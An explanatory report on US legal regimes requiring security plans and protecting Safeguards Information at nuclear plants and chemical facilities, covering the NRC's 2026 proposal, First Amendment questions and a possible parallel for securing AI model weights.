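# Mandatory Security Plans and Secrecy Rules at Nuclear Plants and Chemical Facilities, and Whether AI Law Could Copy Them

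## Background: required security plans and the First Amendment

A security plan is a written account of how a facility or company will detect, delay and stop theft, sabotage or intrusion. US federal law has required such plans from nuclear power plants and from chemical facilities the government ranks as high-risk. It has also limited who may read the plans and who may repeat their contents. Those limits raise questions under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press.

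Two federal agencies have run these regimes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and regulates their safety and security. The NRC uses "safety" to mean operating a plant in a way that protects public health and the environment, and "security" to mean guarding it against people who want to steal nuclear material or sabotage the site. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) coordinates the government's wider defence against terrorist attacks, but the NRC sets the requirements inside the boundary of a commercial nuclear site, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

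The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, regulated security at chemical facilities under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme that began in 2007 and whose legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On the day the authority lapsed, CISA released about 3,300 high-risk facilities from the regulation, in a notice that Chemical Facility Security News reproduced in *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). CISA kept offering voluntary help but said this was no substitute for CFATS, as Industrial Cyber reported in *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023).

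### Why governments do not leave security to the market

Any plant owner has reasons to keep intruders out, since an attack would wreck equipment, hurt employees and stop sales. But those losses may be a small part of the total. *Homeland Security and the Private Sector* (Farmer 2004), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, compares the private cost of an attack, which falls on the business, with the social cost, which also includes dead or injured neighbours, a poisoned environment and damage to other firms. An owner who weighs only the private cost will buy too little security.

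The nuclear figures show how wide the gap could be. Farmer put the economic losses from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US plant, at more than $2 billion. He compared this with a Sandia National Laboratories study of an extreme accident at a reactor near Limerick, Pennsylvania, outside Philadelphia, which estimated 75,000 deaths within a year, 700,000 injuries and about $200 billion in costs. Sandia's researchers assumed a full release of nuclear material, the worst possible weather and no emergency response. Farmer warned that such estimates vary widely and that some industry experts saw little danger. But the argument holds even if the costs are heavily discounted, since a tenth of Sandia's estimate would still be about ten times the losses from Three Mile Island.

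Chemical plants pose an additional risk because thieves can take dangerous materials off site. In *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, testimony to the 9/11 Commission, Orszag (2003) pointed out that a facility with loose security can supply the materials for an attack elsewhere, and that the facility generally does not bear the cost of that attack.

Orszag also explained why the threat of bankruptcy does not fix the owner's incentives. If a company is worth $100 million, an attack that does $200 million of damage and one that does $5 billion would both bankrupt it. Its shareholders would lose the same $100 million either way, so they gain nothing extra by paying to prevent the larger disaster. An owner may also spend less on prevention because it expects a government rescue like the one airlines received after September 2001.

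None of this proves that a given rule is worth having. Orszag himself noted that officials may set the minimum too high or too low, and that a firm that has met the minimum has little reason to exceed it. Farmer allowed that existing safety and environmental rules might already have pushed companies far enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared security regimes across US industries, including nuclear and chemical. It could not determine which approaches produced the best security, because too little information about the regulated companies' performance was public. Secrecy is presumably one reason so little was available.

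### Why the plan matters to regulators and attackers

A regulator could do without plans and dictate details such as the height of every fence. Orszag argued for rules about outcomes instead. For an indoor arena, for example, the government would require the ventilation system to contain a given biological attack within a set time and let the owner choose the equipment. Such rules are cheaper to meet and allow new methods, but an inspector can learn very little from them about what should be in place at a particular gate. A written plan supplies that detail by setting out how the company will reach the required result at its own site. The regulator judges whether the method is good enough, and inspectors can later compare the plan with what they find there.

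The NRC now wants to move further in this direction. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace many of the agency's detailed physical security rules with performance-based ones. The NRC estimated that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fatigue, among other things, would save industry and government between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The proposal carries out part of Executive Order 14300, a 2025 presidential order to overhaul the agency's regulations. It was evidently not yet final in late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule on reactor licensing. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. If the NRC adopts the security proposal, individual plans will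 probably have to include more of the detail now in the regulations.

The same detail makes a plan useful to an attacker. DoD's *Safeguards Information* lists site security plans as protected nuclear security information, alongside patrol routes and schedules, lock combinations, and duress codes, which guards under threat can use to call for help secretly. Someone with these papers knows where to cut the fence and how long the response will take. In the preamble to a proposed rule, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005), the NRC explained that it restricts such information because disclosure could help an adversary prepare an attack and could make the defences less effective at deterring one.

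Secrecy can weaken security, for the economic reasons described above. Farmer counted poor information among the causes of weak security. A company may know how exposed it is while its customers, neighbours and local emergency planners do not, and people who don't know about a weakness can't press anyone to fix it. He also recognised an argument for withholding information when publishing it would make a site a more attractive target, an argument he thought should be weighed against the benefits of openness. The NRC (2014) described a similar balance in a directive on its own handling of security information, between protecting sensitive material and letting the public take a meaningful part in regulation.

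### Four legal acts

A security plan does not automatically come with secrecy, though people often speak of "secret security plans" as if it did. The government can do four different things, and it can do most of them without the others.

The government can require a company to write a security plan. That requirement alone doesn't make the plan secret or give the government a copy, and the company might keep the only copy in its own files.

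A law can require the company to give the plan to a regulator, either for approval or for the record. The NRC's 2026 proposal separates this requirement from the requirement to write a plan. Storage sites for spent nuclear fuel would still need security plans, but they would have to send material to the agency less often.

A law that requires a security plan can forbid people to disclose what the plan contains. It matters a great deal whom this nondisclosure duty binds. It might cover only the company and its staff, or extend to contractors and local police, or even to a stranger who finds a copy on a train. The NRC's rule for nuclear plants is broad on its face, applying to licensees and to any other person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the protected information.

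Finally, the government can refuse to give the plan to members of the public who request it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers records that another federal statute protects from disclosure. FOIA does not apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to demand a plan from the company.

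The last two acts are the easiest to confuse. If the NRC refuses a reporter's request for a plant's security plan and a former guard later gives her several pages of it, the refusal does not determine whether she may print them. It concerned only what the agency had to give her. To stop her from printing them, the government would need a nondisclosure duty that applies to reporters, and it would have to defend that duty under the First Amendment.

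Part of the confusion comes from how Congress writes these laws. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2167*) requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of detailed nuclear security measures, and the same sentence refers to the FOIA exemption for records protected by other statutes. The provision therefore supports both a ban on repeating the information and the NRC's refusal to release it.

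### Protected unclassified information

Security plans for civilian facilities mostly fall between public records, which anyone may see, and classified information, which officials have marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that they need the specific information for an authorised task. Private companies write the security plans, and guards, contractors and local police, many of whom hold no clearance, have to work from them. But the plans are too useful to an attacker to be made public.

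Lawmakers have therefore created a middle category of unclassified information that the law still protects. The lightest protection is for an agency to keep a document out of the public file, as it might with personnel records or a company's trade secrets. Under the strictest rules, people who hold the information must lock it up, mark it and share it only with those who need it, or face penalties.

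Both regimes place relatively strict controls on unclassified information. The nuclear category is Safeguards Information (SGI), which the NRC handles much as it handles Confidential material, the lowest classified level, according to the NRC's *Information Security*. The chemical category is Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), which the CFATS rules created. Having a document in either category does not entitle a person to pass it on, even though the document is unclassified.

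The NRC may treat information about a weakness in a plant's physical protection as classified if the operator has not compensated for the weakness by other means, even if the plant is not a classified facility. The decision depends on the nature of the weakness and its possible consequences.

### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment restricts only the government. It doesn't apply to a confidentiality contract between a private plant owner and its guards, but a federal rule that silences the same guards must comply with it. Five terms recur in disputes over such rules.

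Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. For example, a regulation might require a plant owner to post a sign at the gate naming the chemicals inside.

A prior restraint is an order or rule that forbids speech before it happens, such as a judge's order that a newspaper not print a guard schedule. A fine imposed after the schedule is published is a later penalty. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of later penalties because a prior restraint keeps readers from ever seeing the words.

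A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. For example, a ban on describing the guards' patrols to outsiders would be content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers near the guard post would be content-neutral because it would apply regardless of what the speaker said.

Courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules. Such a rule survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, so a ban on describing a plant's patrols could fail if the plant could protect itself equally well by changing the patrol times every week.

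Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, and courts ordinarily use it for content-neutral rules. The law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts would probably uphold the loudspeaker ban if the noise kept guards from hearing an alarm and the ban applied only where the noise had that effect.

These terms apply to different legal acts. An order to write or submit a plan raises the question of compelled speech. A nondisclosure duty involves the other four terms, and it looks content-based because an official has to examine what someone said to know whether it broke the rule. Which test applies is still unsettled, because courts have given the government more leeway over people who received information through a position of trust than over outsiders. An agency that denies a FOIA request does not restrict anyone's speech, and disputes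 over denials are mostly about what the statutes permit.

### The question about AI

The model weights held by companies that develop advanced AI could also attract thieves, and their loss could harm outsiders. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Mitch and colleagues drew on the nuclear and chemical programmes to sketch a regime in which developers of high-risk models would submit security plans to a federal body for review, approval and inspection. A plan might describe who can copy the weights, how the company protects its internal systems, and how it guards the results of sensitive tests. Could Congress require such a plan and then impose the kind of secrecy that covers nuclear and chemical plans? If so, would the duty of silence bind only the company, or also an employee who thinks the plan is a sham, an outside researcher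 who finds a hole in it, and a newspaper that obtains a copy?

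## Nuclear plant security plans

A company needs an approved security plan before it can run a nuclear power plant in the United States. It submits the plan with its licence application. Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plan, the company has to follow it, keep it current and show that it works, including in exercises against mock attackers.

### From application to licence condition

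The NRC's regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Under section 50.34, an applicant for a reactor operating licence must show that the reactor is safe to run and explain how it will protect the plant. Section 73.55 contains the main security requirements, which each company must carry out through four plans.

The physical security plan covers fences, alarms, searches, access to buildings and armed guards. The training and qualification plan describes how the company chooses its guards and tests their skills, including shooting. The safeguards contingency plan assigns decisions and actions for particular emergencies, such as an intruder at the fence. The cybersecurity plan covers computers and networks that support safety, security or emergency preparedness.

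NRC staff review the plans to decide whether the measures would meet the requirements at that site. Once the NRC approves them, the operating licence requires the company to carry them out. If a plan specifies two guards at a gate and an inspector finds one, the company has violated its licence, even if no general regulation mentions that gate. The NRC can fine the company or order it to change its practices.

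Section 50.54(p), a condition of every reactor's operating licence, governs changes to security plans. If a change would make a plan less effective, the company must apply for a licence amendment and wait for approval. It can make any other change at once, but must report it to the NRC within two months. The company is therefore the first to judge whether a change weakens the plan, and the NRC might not review that judgement until the change is in place.

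### The design basis threat

The number of guards a plant needs depends on whom they might have to fight. The NRC specifies this in the design basis threat, which describes the attacking force a plant must be able to defeat.

The public description is in 10 CFR 73.1. It includes a violent assault by well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to target. They may arrive in one group or several, with automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The regulation also covers an insider threat, vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyberattacks. It does not specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

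Those details are in a separate adversary characteristics document. The NRC rules on information protection list that document, and the guidance for applying it, as Safeguards Information. Plant owners must therefore meet a binding standard whose most important figures the public can't read.

The threat that reactor owners must defend against also has an upper limit. Under 10 CFR 50.13, they do not have to design defences against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else, so an owner can comply fully and still be unable to hold off an army. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, the NRC described the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors.

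### From target set to armed response

The next step is to work out what the attackers would try to destroy. Reactors have backup systems, so wrecking one machine is rarely enough. A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to disable or prevent to cause a serious release of radiation or, under the current rule, severe damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

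Suppose a reactor needs a pump to cool its core even after it shuts down. It has two pumps in separate rooms, and either can do the job alone. The target set is both pumps, so the guards succeed if they save either one. A real plant has many target sets, which may include power supplies and valves, and the guards need to save at least one item in every set.

Suppose an alarm sounds as attackers start to cut the inner fence. They need 30 seconds to get through it, 40 seconds to reach the building, 120 seconds to break down a pump-room door and 30 seconds to set off explosives. If they split up and attack both pump rooms at once, they will destroy both pumps 220 seconds after the alarm.

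Meanwhile, an officer takes 15 seconds to check the cameras and confirm that the alarm is real. Armed responders need another 90 seconds to reach positions covering the pump rooms, so they are in place after 105 seconds, with 115 seconds to spare. But if the fence alarm fails and the first warning comes when the attackers start on the doors, 70 seconds into the attack, the margin falls to 45 seconds. The company could increase the margin with stronger doors or a guard post nearer the pumps.

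The plan must also provide enough responders, with suitable weapons and cover, to defeat the force described in the adversary characteristics document. The NRC summarizes the overall requirement as the ability to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize threats". In the example, the fence alarm detects the attackers, the camera check assesses the alarm, and the responders interdict and neutralize the attackers. The NRC treats the size, weapons and arrival times of response forces as Safeguards Information.

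### Inspections and mock attacks

Inspectors can check whether a camera works or a guard is at the right post, but these checks show less clearly whether the whole defence would hold. The NRC and the companies therefore stage mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. One team plays the attackers and tries to reach a complete target set while the guards try to stop it.

The NRC runs some of these exercises itself. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required it to test the guards at licensed facilities at least once every three years, simulating the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and to make companies correct serious weaknesses. The public learns the results only in general terms.

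Companies also run their own exercises as part of guard training. Under the current rules, every guard on a shift that would respond to an attack must take part in one full exercise a year. Companies must also hold four tactical response drills a year, in which guards practise defending particular target sets. In the invented plant, a drill might cover only the corridor outside one pump room.

### The 2026 proposal

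On 26 June 2026 the NRC published a proposal to rewrite much of this system. It would keep the design basis threat and the four basic security functions for most reactors, but give owners more choice in how to perform those functions. The main changes for power reactors are as follows.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required level of confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
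| Outcome to prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A release of radiation above set doses |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the site's strategy needs |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's full exercise | Every year | Once every three years |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | Timing based on risk |

When the NRC (2026) announced the changes, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the advocacy group's director of nuclear power safety, called the changes a return to the complacency that preceded the September 2001 attacks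 and said their clear objective was to save reactor owners money.

The change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" may be one of the smallest reductions in the security requirements, although it sounds like the largest. The NRC traced it to a 2016 decision in which its commissioners found the two phrases functionally equivalent and said that staff should not apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. If the phrases mean the same thing, the new wording alone would not let an owner remove any guards. It could still influence how strictly NRC staff read the more flexible requirements around it.

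#### Guards and drills

Without the ten-responder minimum, an owner would have to work out how many responders its site needs to defeat the design basis threat, and the answer could be more or fewer than ten. One argument for the change is that a small reactor with few targets may not need the same force as a large one. But the public can read the minimum in the regulation, while the actual number at each plant is Safeguards Information, so removing the minimum would leave neighbours with no published number to rely on.

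For a new plant, the NRC would judge the owner's choices when it reviewed the physical security plan. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements or adopt the new options through the section 50.54(p) process, and the NRC would check the results by inspection. An owner that wanted fewer responders would presumably have to show that the change did not make its plan less effective, but the NRC might not review the owner's conclusion until after the responders had been cut.

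The proposal would also let current and future plants rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. Lyman objected that local police have other duties that could delay them, and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He did not mention in his statement that an owner would need the Commission's approval before relying solely on outside responders.

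If the police station is 15 minutes from the invented plant, officers would arrive more than 11 minutes after the attackers had destroyed both pumps. To rely on the police, the owner would have to prove that barriers would hold the attackers for much longer, or that losing the pumps would not lead to a dangerous release. The NRC expects the alternatives in its proposal to suit mostly new designs with security built in, but it did not restrict the police option to those designs.

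The NRC defended the cut in drills by saying that mature training programmes have consistently shown that guards keep up their skills. It added that full exercises use the most resources and that each company would still hold at least one a year to test its whole defence. The training record comes from guards on the present schedule, so it is weak evidence of how well they would perform with half the drills. Under the new schedule, a guard who left within three years might never take part in a full exercise.

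#### The radiation limit

Lyman most sharply criticized the proposed change to what guards must prevent. The proposal would replace core damage and spent fuel sabotage with radiation doses above limits that the NRC already uses to assess reactor sites. One limit is 25 rem over any two hours for a person at the edge of the area the plant controls. The NRC wants a standard that also fits reactors without a conventional core. According to Lyman, the change would make it acceptable for terrorists to cause a disaster worse than Three Mile Island.

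The dose figures support his point about the size of the permitted release. The NRC estimates that the highest dose at the site boundary during the Three Mile Island accident was less than 0.1 rem, so a release could produce more than 200 times that dose and still meet the limit. About half the core melted in that accident, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. If an attack had the same result, the plant's security would be judged a failure under the current rule but could be judged a success under the new one.

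The NRC responded to the concern about existing reactors by saying they would comply if they kept preventing core damage and spent fuel sabotage. But an owner could instead adopt the new objective and try to show that radiation would stay below the limit even if attackers damaged the core. How much protection the change removes depends on how many owners do this and how carefully the NRC checks their analyses.

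#### Plants with no achievable target sets

The proposal would also let some reactors avoid most of section 73.55. An owner would look for "achievable" target sets, which are those that meet three conditions: the design basis attackers can disable the set, nobody can remedy the situation in time once the attackers stop interfering, and the loss leads irreversibly to a release above the dose limits.

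The next step depends on the result and on whether the owner relied on active measures, such as armed guards, alarms or emergency action by operators. If an achievable target set exists, section 73.55 applies through all four plans. The invented plant has such a set if losing both pumps would cause a release above the limits.

Now suppose that the plant's operators keep a portable pump they can connect in 40 minutes, and that the core can safely go an hour without cooling. They can prevent the release if someone clears the attackers within 20 minutes. The plant might then have no achievable target set, but only because of active measures. It would still need the four plans, though it could limit its security programme to making sure those measures work.

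The largest exemption is for a plant that has no achievable target set even without active measures. An example might be a reactor cooled by natural air flow whose fuel would keep the release below the limits whatever the attackers destroyed. The plant's owner would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55, including the minimum requirements for guards and, it seems, the duty to prepare all four plans. Rules on cybersecurity, Safeguards Information and theft of nuclear material would still apply where relevant, as would lighter checks on people with access to the plant.

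The exemption is sensible in principle, because the argument for requiring a guard force to protect the public is much weaker if no attack within the design basis threat could cause serious harm outside the plant. But the whole defence then depends on an engineering analysis, and an error in it might not be discovered until an attack. Outsiders would also struggle to check the analysis, since the details of the assumed attackers are protected from disclosure.

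#### Savings and stricter rules

The NRC estimates give some support to Lyman's point about money. The package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, and all but $3.4 million to $6.7 million of that would go to industry. The total comes to $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year. That is less than $1 million a year for each of the roughly 55 power plant sites, and it includes savings from drug testing and other changes unrelated to guards. The NRC evidently does not expect most owners to cut their guard forces deeply, although savings could be larger if many of them used the new options.

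Other parts of the package would loosen rules away from the reactor. Some spent fuel storage sites that stand apart from an operating reactor would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat. The NRC would drop about 19 per cent of the controls in its main cybersecurity guidance, and companies could view Safeguards Information on suitably protected computer networks.

The proposal is stricter about some nuclear fuel, a change that UCS welcomed. Many experimental small reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which has a higher share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction than ordinary reactor fuel and could be useful to someone trying to build a bomb. HALEU falls into a middle security category, whose rules date from 1979. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered extra protection for fuel plants holding either more sensitive or less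 sensitive material, but it never wrote equivalent measures for the middle category because no fuel plant was licensed to hold it. The proposed rule would require companies to detect theft promptly, keep the material in a controlled area and delay anyone trying to remove it in bulk.

#### Status of the rule

The public had until 27 July to comment. In March, NRC officials had said they were on course to finish the wider overhaul by the presidential order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule. That month Nieh told Reuters that the overhaul as a whole would continue well into 2027, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s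 overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The security rule was still a proposal at the start of December 2026, so the existing requirements, including the minimum of ten armed responders, remained in force.

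## Safeguards Information

Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in June 1980, giving the NRC power to restrict Safeguards Information (SGI), including plant security plans.

### What section 147 allows

Section 147, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to write regulations, after public comment, or issue orders "as necessary" to prevent unauthorised disclosure. The NRC can act quickly by issuing an order, which doesn't require a comment period.

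The information must specifically identify a particular company's detailed measures for guarding or keeping track of significant amounts of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), for guarding significant amounts of less sensitive nuclear material, or for protecting equipment vital to a plant's safety. The location of that equipment is also covered. In the invented plant with two cooling pumps, a drawing that labels both pump rooms as vital would fall within the section, but a textbook that explains why reactors need cooling pumps would not, because it identifies no company's measures.

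Information on a covered subject is protected only if the NRC also finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national defence and security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. A memo showing that a camera does not capture the fence at night would probably meet this test, but one showing that a company overpaid for guard uniforms would not, however embarrassing it was. Section 147 has no exception for evidence of wrongdoing, so it can cover information that is both embarrassing and dangerous, such as a record of guards sleeping on duty.

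Even when disclosure would cause the harm needed to justify restrictions, the NRC must use only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. Whenever it issues a regulation or order under the section, it must send Congress a report that identifies the type of information, justifies the finding of harm, and explains why the restrictions are the minimum needed, including a discussion of alternatives.

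Congress also barred the NRC from using the Act to stop public disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of spent fuel and certain other nuclear materials, and from using section 147 to withhold information from the authorised committees of Congress. The NRC's regulations still protect the schedules and itineraries of specific shipments until 10 days after the last shipment in a series. A town could therefore learn that spent fuel travels on its railway line but not when the next train is due.

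Anyone who breaks the rules, "whether or not a licensee", can face a civil penalty. The Act set the maximum at $100,000 per violation per day, and the government adjusts it for inflation. Section 147 also applies the Act's criminal provisions to violations of its regulations. A wilful violation can bring up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

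A court can review the NRC's decision that section 147 applies to particular information, using the procedure in the Freedom of Information Act. The judge considers the matter afresh, may read the document in private and requires the agency to justify withholding it. This procedure suits a person who has been refused a record, but is less clearly suited to someone who already has the information and wants to know whether it is safe to publish.

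### How the rules grew

The NRC issued its first SGI regulation in 1981. It mainly covered nuclear power plants, sites with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to be useful for making a bomb, and certain shipments.

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC extended the restrictions largely through orders to particular companies. Some of these, such as firms that use powerful radioactive sources to sterilise medical equipment, had never handled SGI before. The NRC considered the full controls excessive for many of these companies, so it created a class with lighter controls, called "modified handling".

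In February 2005 the NRC proposed to put the requirements from these orders into its general regulations. That August, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 extended fingerprinting and Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) criminal history checks, which had applied mainly to people at power plants, to a much wider group of people with access to SGI. The NRC published a revised proposal in October 2006 and the final rule in October 2008. That rule, with later amendments, is now sections 73.21 to 73.23 of the NRC's regulations.

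Congress had meanwhile lost one way to monitor how the NRC used its power. Section 147 originally required the NRC to report every quarter on how it had applied each regulation and order, but a law that cut many agency reports ended that requirement in May 2000. When the largest expansion of SGI began, the NRC still had to justify new restrictions as it issued them, but it no longer had to report regularly on how it applied them.

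### Whom the duty binds

The NRC requires anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it, under section 73.21. A consultant produces SGI when she calculates how long a particular door would hold against explosives. A police dispatcher receives it when the plant sends him its response plan, and a passenger acquires it when he finds that plan on a train.

These people have a duty to protect the information even if they have signed nothing, whereas a confidentiality agreement binds only those who accept it. Besides keeping SGI secret, anyone who has it must set up a system to protect it. Under a literal reading of the regulation, the train passenger would need a locked security container and could show the plan only to people who met the conditions for access. He probably wouldn't meet those conditions himself, so his safest course would be to hand the document to the NRC or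 the plant.

The rule also makes no exception for journalists or outside researchers, though the First Amendment might prevent the NRC from enforcing it against them.

The NRC presumes that federal, state, tribal and local law enforcement agencies have good enough procedures for protecting information, so a county sheriff doesn't have to adopt a nuclear plant's procedures before receiving its security plans.

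### What the regulation protects

Section 73.22 sets out the full controls, which apply to power reactors, most other major nuclear facilities and certain shipments. The NRC's detailed list of protected information includes alarm wiring, emergency power for security equipment and the design of a site's security communications, as well as the plans, guard schedules and attacker details already described. For shipments, it also covers devices that immobilise the vehicle, the capabilities of local police and the safe havens along the route.

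The NRC protects site drawings and alarm layouts as SGI only if they show features that the public could not easily discern. A sketch of buried sensors would therefore be SGI, but not a sketch of a fence visible from the road.

Most items on the list are protected because they belong to a listed type. A guard captain who marks a patrol schedule doesn't need to decide whether its release would help an attacker, because the NRC has already made that judgement for patrol schedules in general. The regulation repeats the statutory harm test only for less predictable material, such as an engineering analysis that reveals details of a site. The lists make the rule easier to follow, but also make it easier to protect a document whose release would do little harm.

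The parts of an inspection report that describe a site's security system in detail or reveal an uncorrected weakness are SGI. Once the company has fixed a weakness, the NRC considers whether it can disclose it, taking into account how disclosure would affect other sites with similar systems. For example, if inspectors find that a strong magnet opens a certain lock, and the plant replaces all its locks, neighbours might still not learn of the problem because ten other plants use the same lock.

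### Who marks it and who can unmark it

The person who decides that a document contains SGI is often an employee of the company the document describes. The document's first page must show that person's name, title and organisation, the date of the decision and a warning about civil and criminal sanctions. Every page must have a conspicuous marking at the top and bottom.

The Safeguards Information marking often does not show which sentences are sensitive. The NRC requires people to mark individual passages only in correspondence to and from the agency, such as a cover letter, and not in the attachments. A guard reading a 200-page plan may be unable to tell from the page whether a paragraph about staff parking is protected.

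SGI has no general expiry date. A document must leave the category when its contents no longer meet the criteria, but the company that marked it can't always decide this alone. The NRC must make the decision, or someone else must make it with NRC approval or in consultation with whoever made the original designation. Before releasing a document, whoever makes the decision must check that it would not reveal SGI when combined with other unprotected information. An old floor plan might be harmless by itself but useful to an attacker who also has a public photograph of the new guard tower.

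These arrangements make it easier to mark a document than to unmark it. A company that marks too little risks a penalty, while the NRC's regulation sets no specific penalty for marking too much. The NRC has the duty to use minimum restrictions, but it does not see every document when an employee stamps it.

### Access and handling

To see SGI, a person must normally have a need to know, undergo a fingerprint-based FBI criminal history check, and be found trustworthy and reliable through a background check or another method the NRC has approved.

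The need-to-know test applies to each document separately, so an electrician who repairs the cameras and has passed both checks may see the cameras' wiring diagram but not the guards' duress codes. Some officials, including members of Congress, state governors and police officers, are exempt from the two checks because of their positions, but they must still meet the need-to-know test.

When no authorised person is watching a document, it must be kept in a locked security container that doesn't reveal its contents. Anyone sending it out must put it in two sealed wrappers, one inside the other, with the SGI marking only on the inner one. It can then go by ordinary first-class mail. Paper documents that are no longer needed must be destroyed. Shredding is sufficient if the pieces are no wider than a quarter of an inch and the pages are thoroughly mixed.

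The rules are much stricter for computers than for the post. A company can write or store SGI only on a stand-alone computer with no connection to a network that unauthorised people can use. If the computer is not kept in an approved container, its operating system, software and saved files must be on removable storage that goes into a locked container after use. A laptop is acceptable if the company locks it up whenever it is not in use. The company can email SGI files if it encrypts them with a method the NRC has approved.

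#### Modified handling

Section 73.23 sets out the lighter controls. The access tests are the same as for other SGI, but a locked file drawer or cabinet is enough for storage. A company can also use an ordinary computer at its own site if it protects the files with a password or encryption.

This class is now small. In 2014 the NRC moved companies that hold radioactive materials out of it, and section 73.21 now applies modified handling only to non-power reactors with nuclear material of moderate or low strategic significance. Most of these are research and test reactors, many of them at universities. Lighter rules make sense for them because an attack on a small research reactor would usually threaten far fewer people than an attack on a power plant.

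### Access in a licensing hearing

People who live near a plant, or groups that represent them, can ask for a hearing on a licence application. To argue that the plant's security is inadequate, they may need restricted documents, which the SGI rules let them see only in limited circumstances.

The need-to-know test is different in a hearing, where the information must be necessary for a person to raise or argue a specific contention (a disputed point in the case). The person must also have enough knowledge, skill, training or education to use it effectively. A former guard commander who challenges the response time in one part of a plan might pass, but a resident with a general fear of terrorism would not.

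The originator of the information makes the first decision about access, unless the NRC staff also have the information, in which case they decide. A company could therefore be the first to judge whether its opponent needs an internal security study that the company has never sent to the NRC. If the two sides disagree, the presiding officer of the hearing decides. The title of one NRC procedural rule, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, refers to review, before the case ends, of rulings on access requests by "potential parties", meaning people who have not yet won the right to take part.

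#### The Catawba case

A dispute over the Catawba plant in South Carolina shows why access matters. In 2003 Duke Energy asked the NRC to let it load four test assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium with plutonium. The plutonium came from surplus US nuclear weapons. Thieves could try to extract the plutonium for a bomb, so the fresh fuel came under stricter security rules than ordinary reactor fuel. Duke asked for exemptions from some of those rules.

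The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a regional campaign group, opposed the application. Its expert was Edwin Lyman, who later criticised the NRC's 2026 security proposal. To argue that the exemptions were dangerous, he needed to know what protection Duke would provide without the usual measures and what kind of attack the plant had to withstand. Much of this information was in protected documents.

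Lyman saw some of the material under an order that barred him from disclosing it, but the NRC staff resisted other requests. In rulings during 2004, the Commission allowed access only to documents needed for the specific dispute about the plutonium fuel, not to those that would merely help an expert understand the plant's security in general. The NRC approved the test in March 2005, and Duke loaded the assemblies that year.

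If the League made the same request under the present regulation, it would have to link each document to a contention about a particular exemption. Duke would have given its security submission to the NRC, so the agency's staff would decide whether Lyman needed it and was qualified to use it. He would also need the FBI check and the trustworthiness review. If the staff refused, the League could take the dispute to the presiding officer.

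The first step is probably the hardest, because Lyman would have to explain what was wrong with the fuel's protection before he could read the full description of it. The regulation eases this problem by allowing access to information that someone needs to raise a contention, as well as to argue one that the presiding officer has already accepted. But the person must still know enough to say which document is necessary and why.

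An opponent may also have less time in future. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that on 30 October 2026 the NRC finalised a hearing rule meant to complete most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. Hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a contention, and will no longer wait for staff to finish their technical review. The rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication, which the agency expected in early November.

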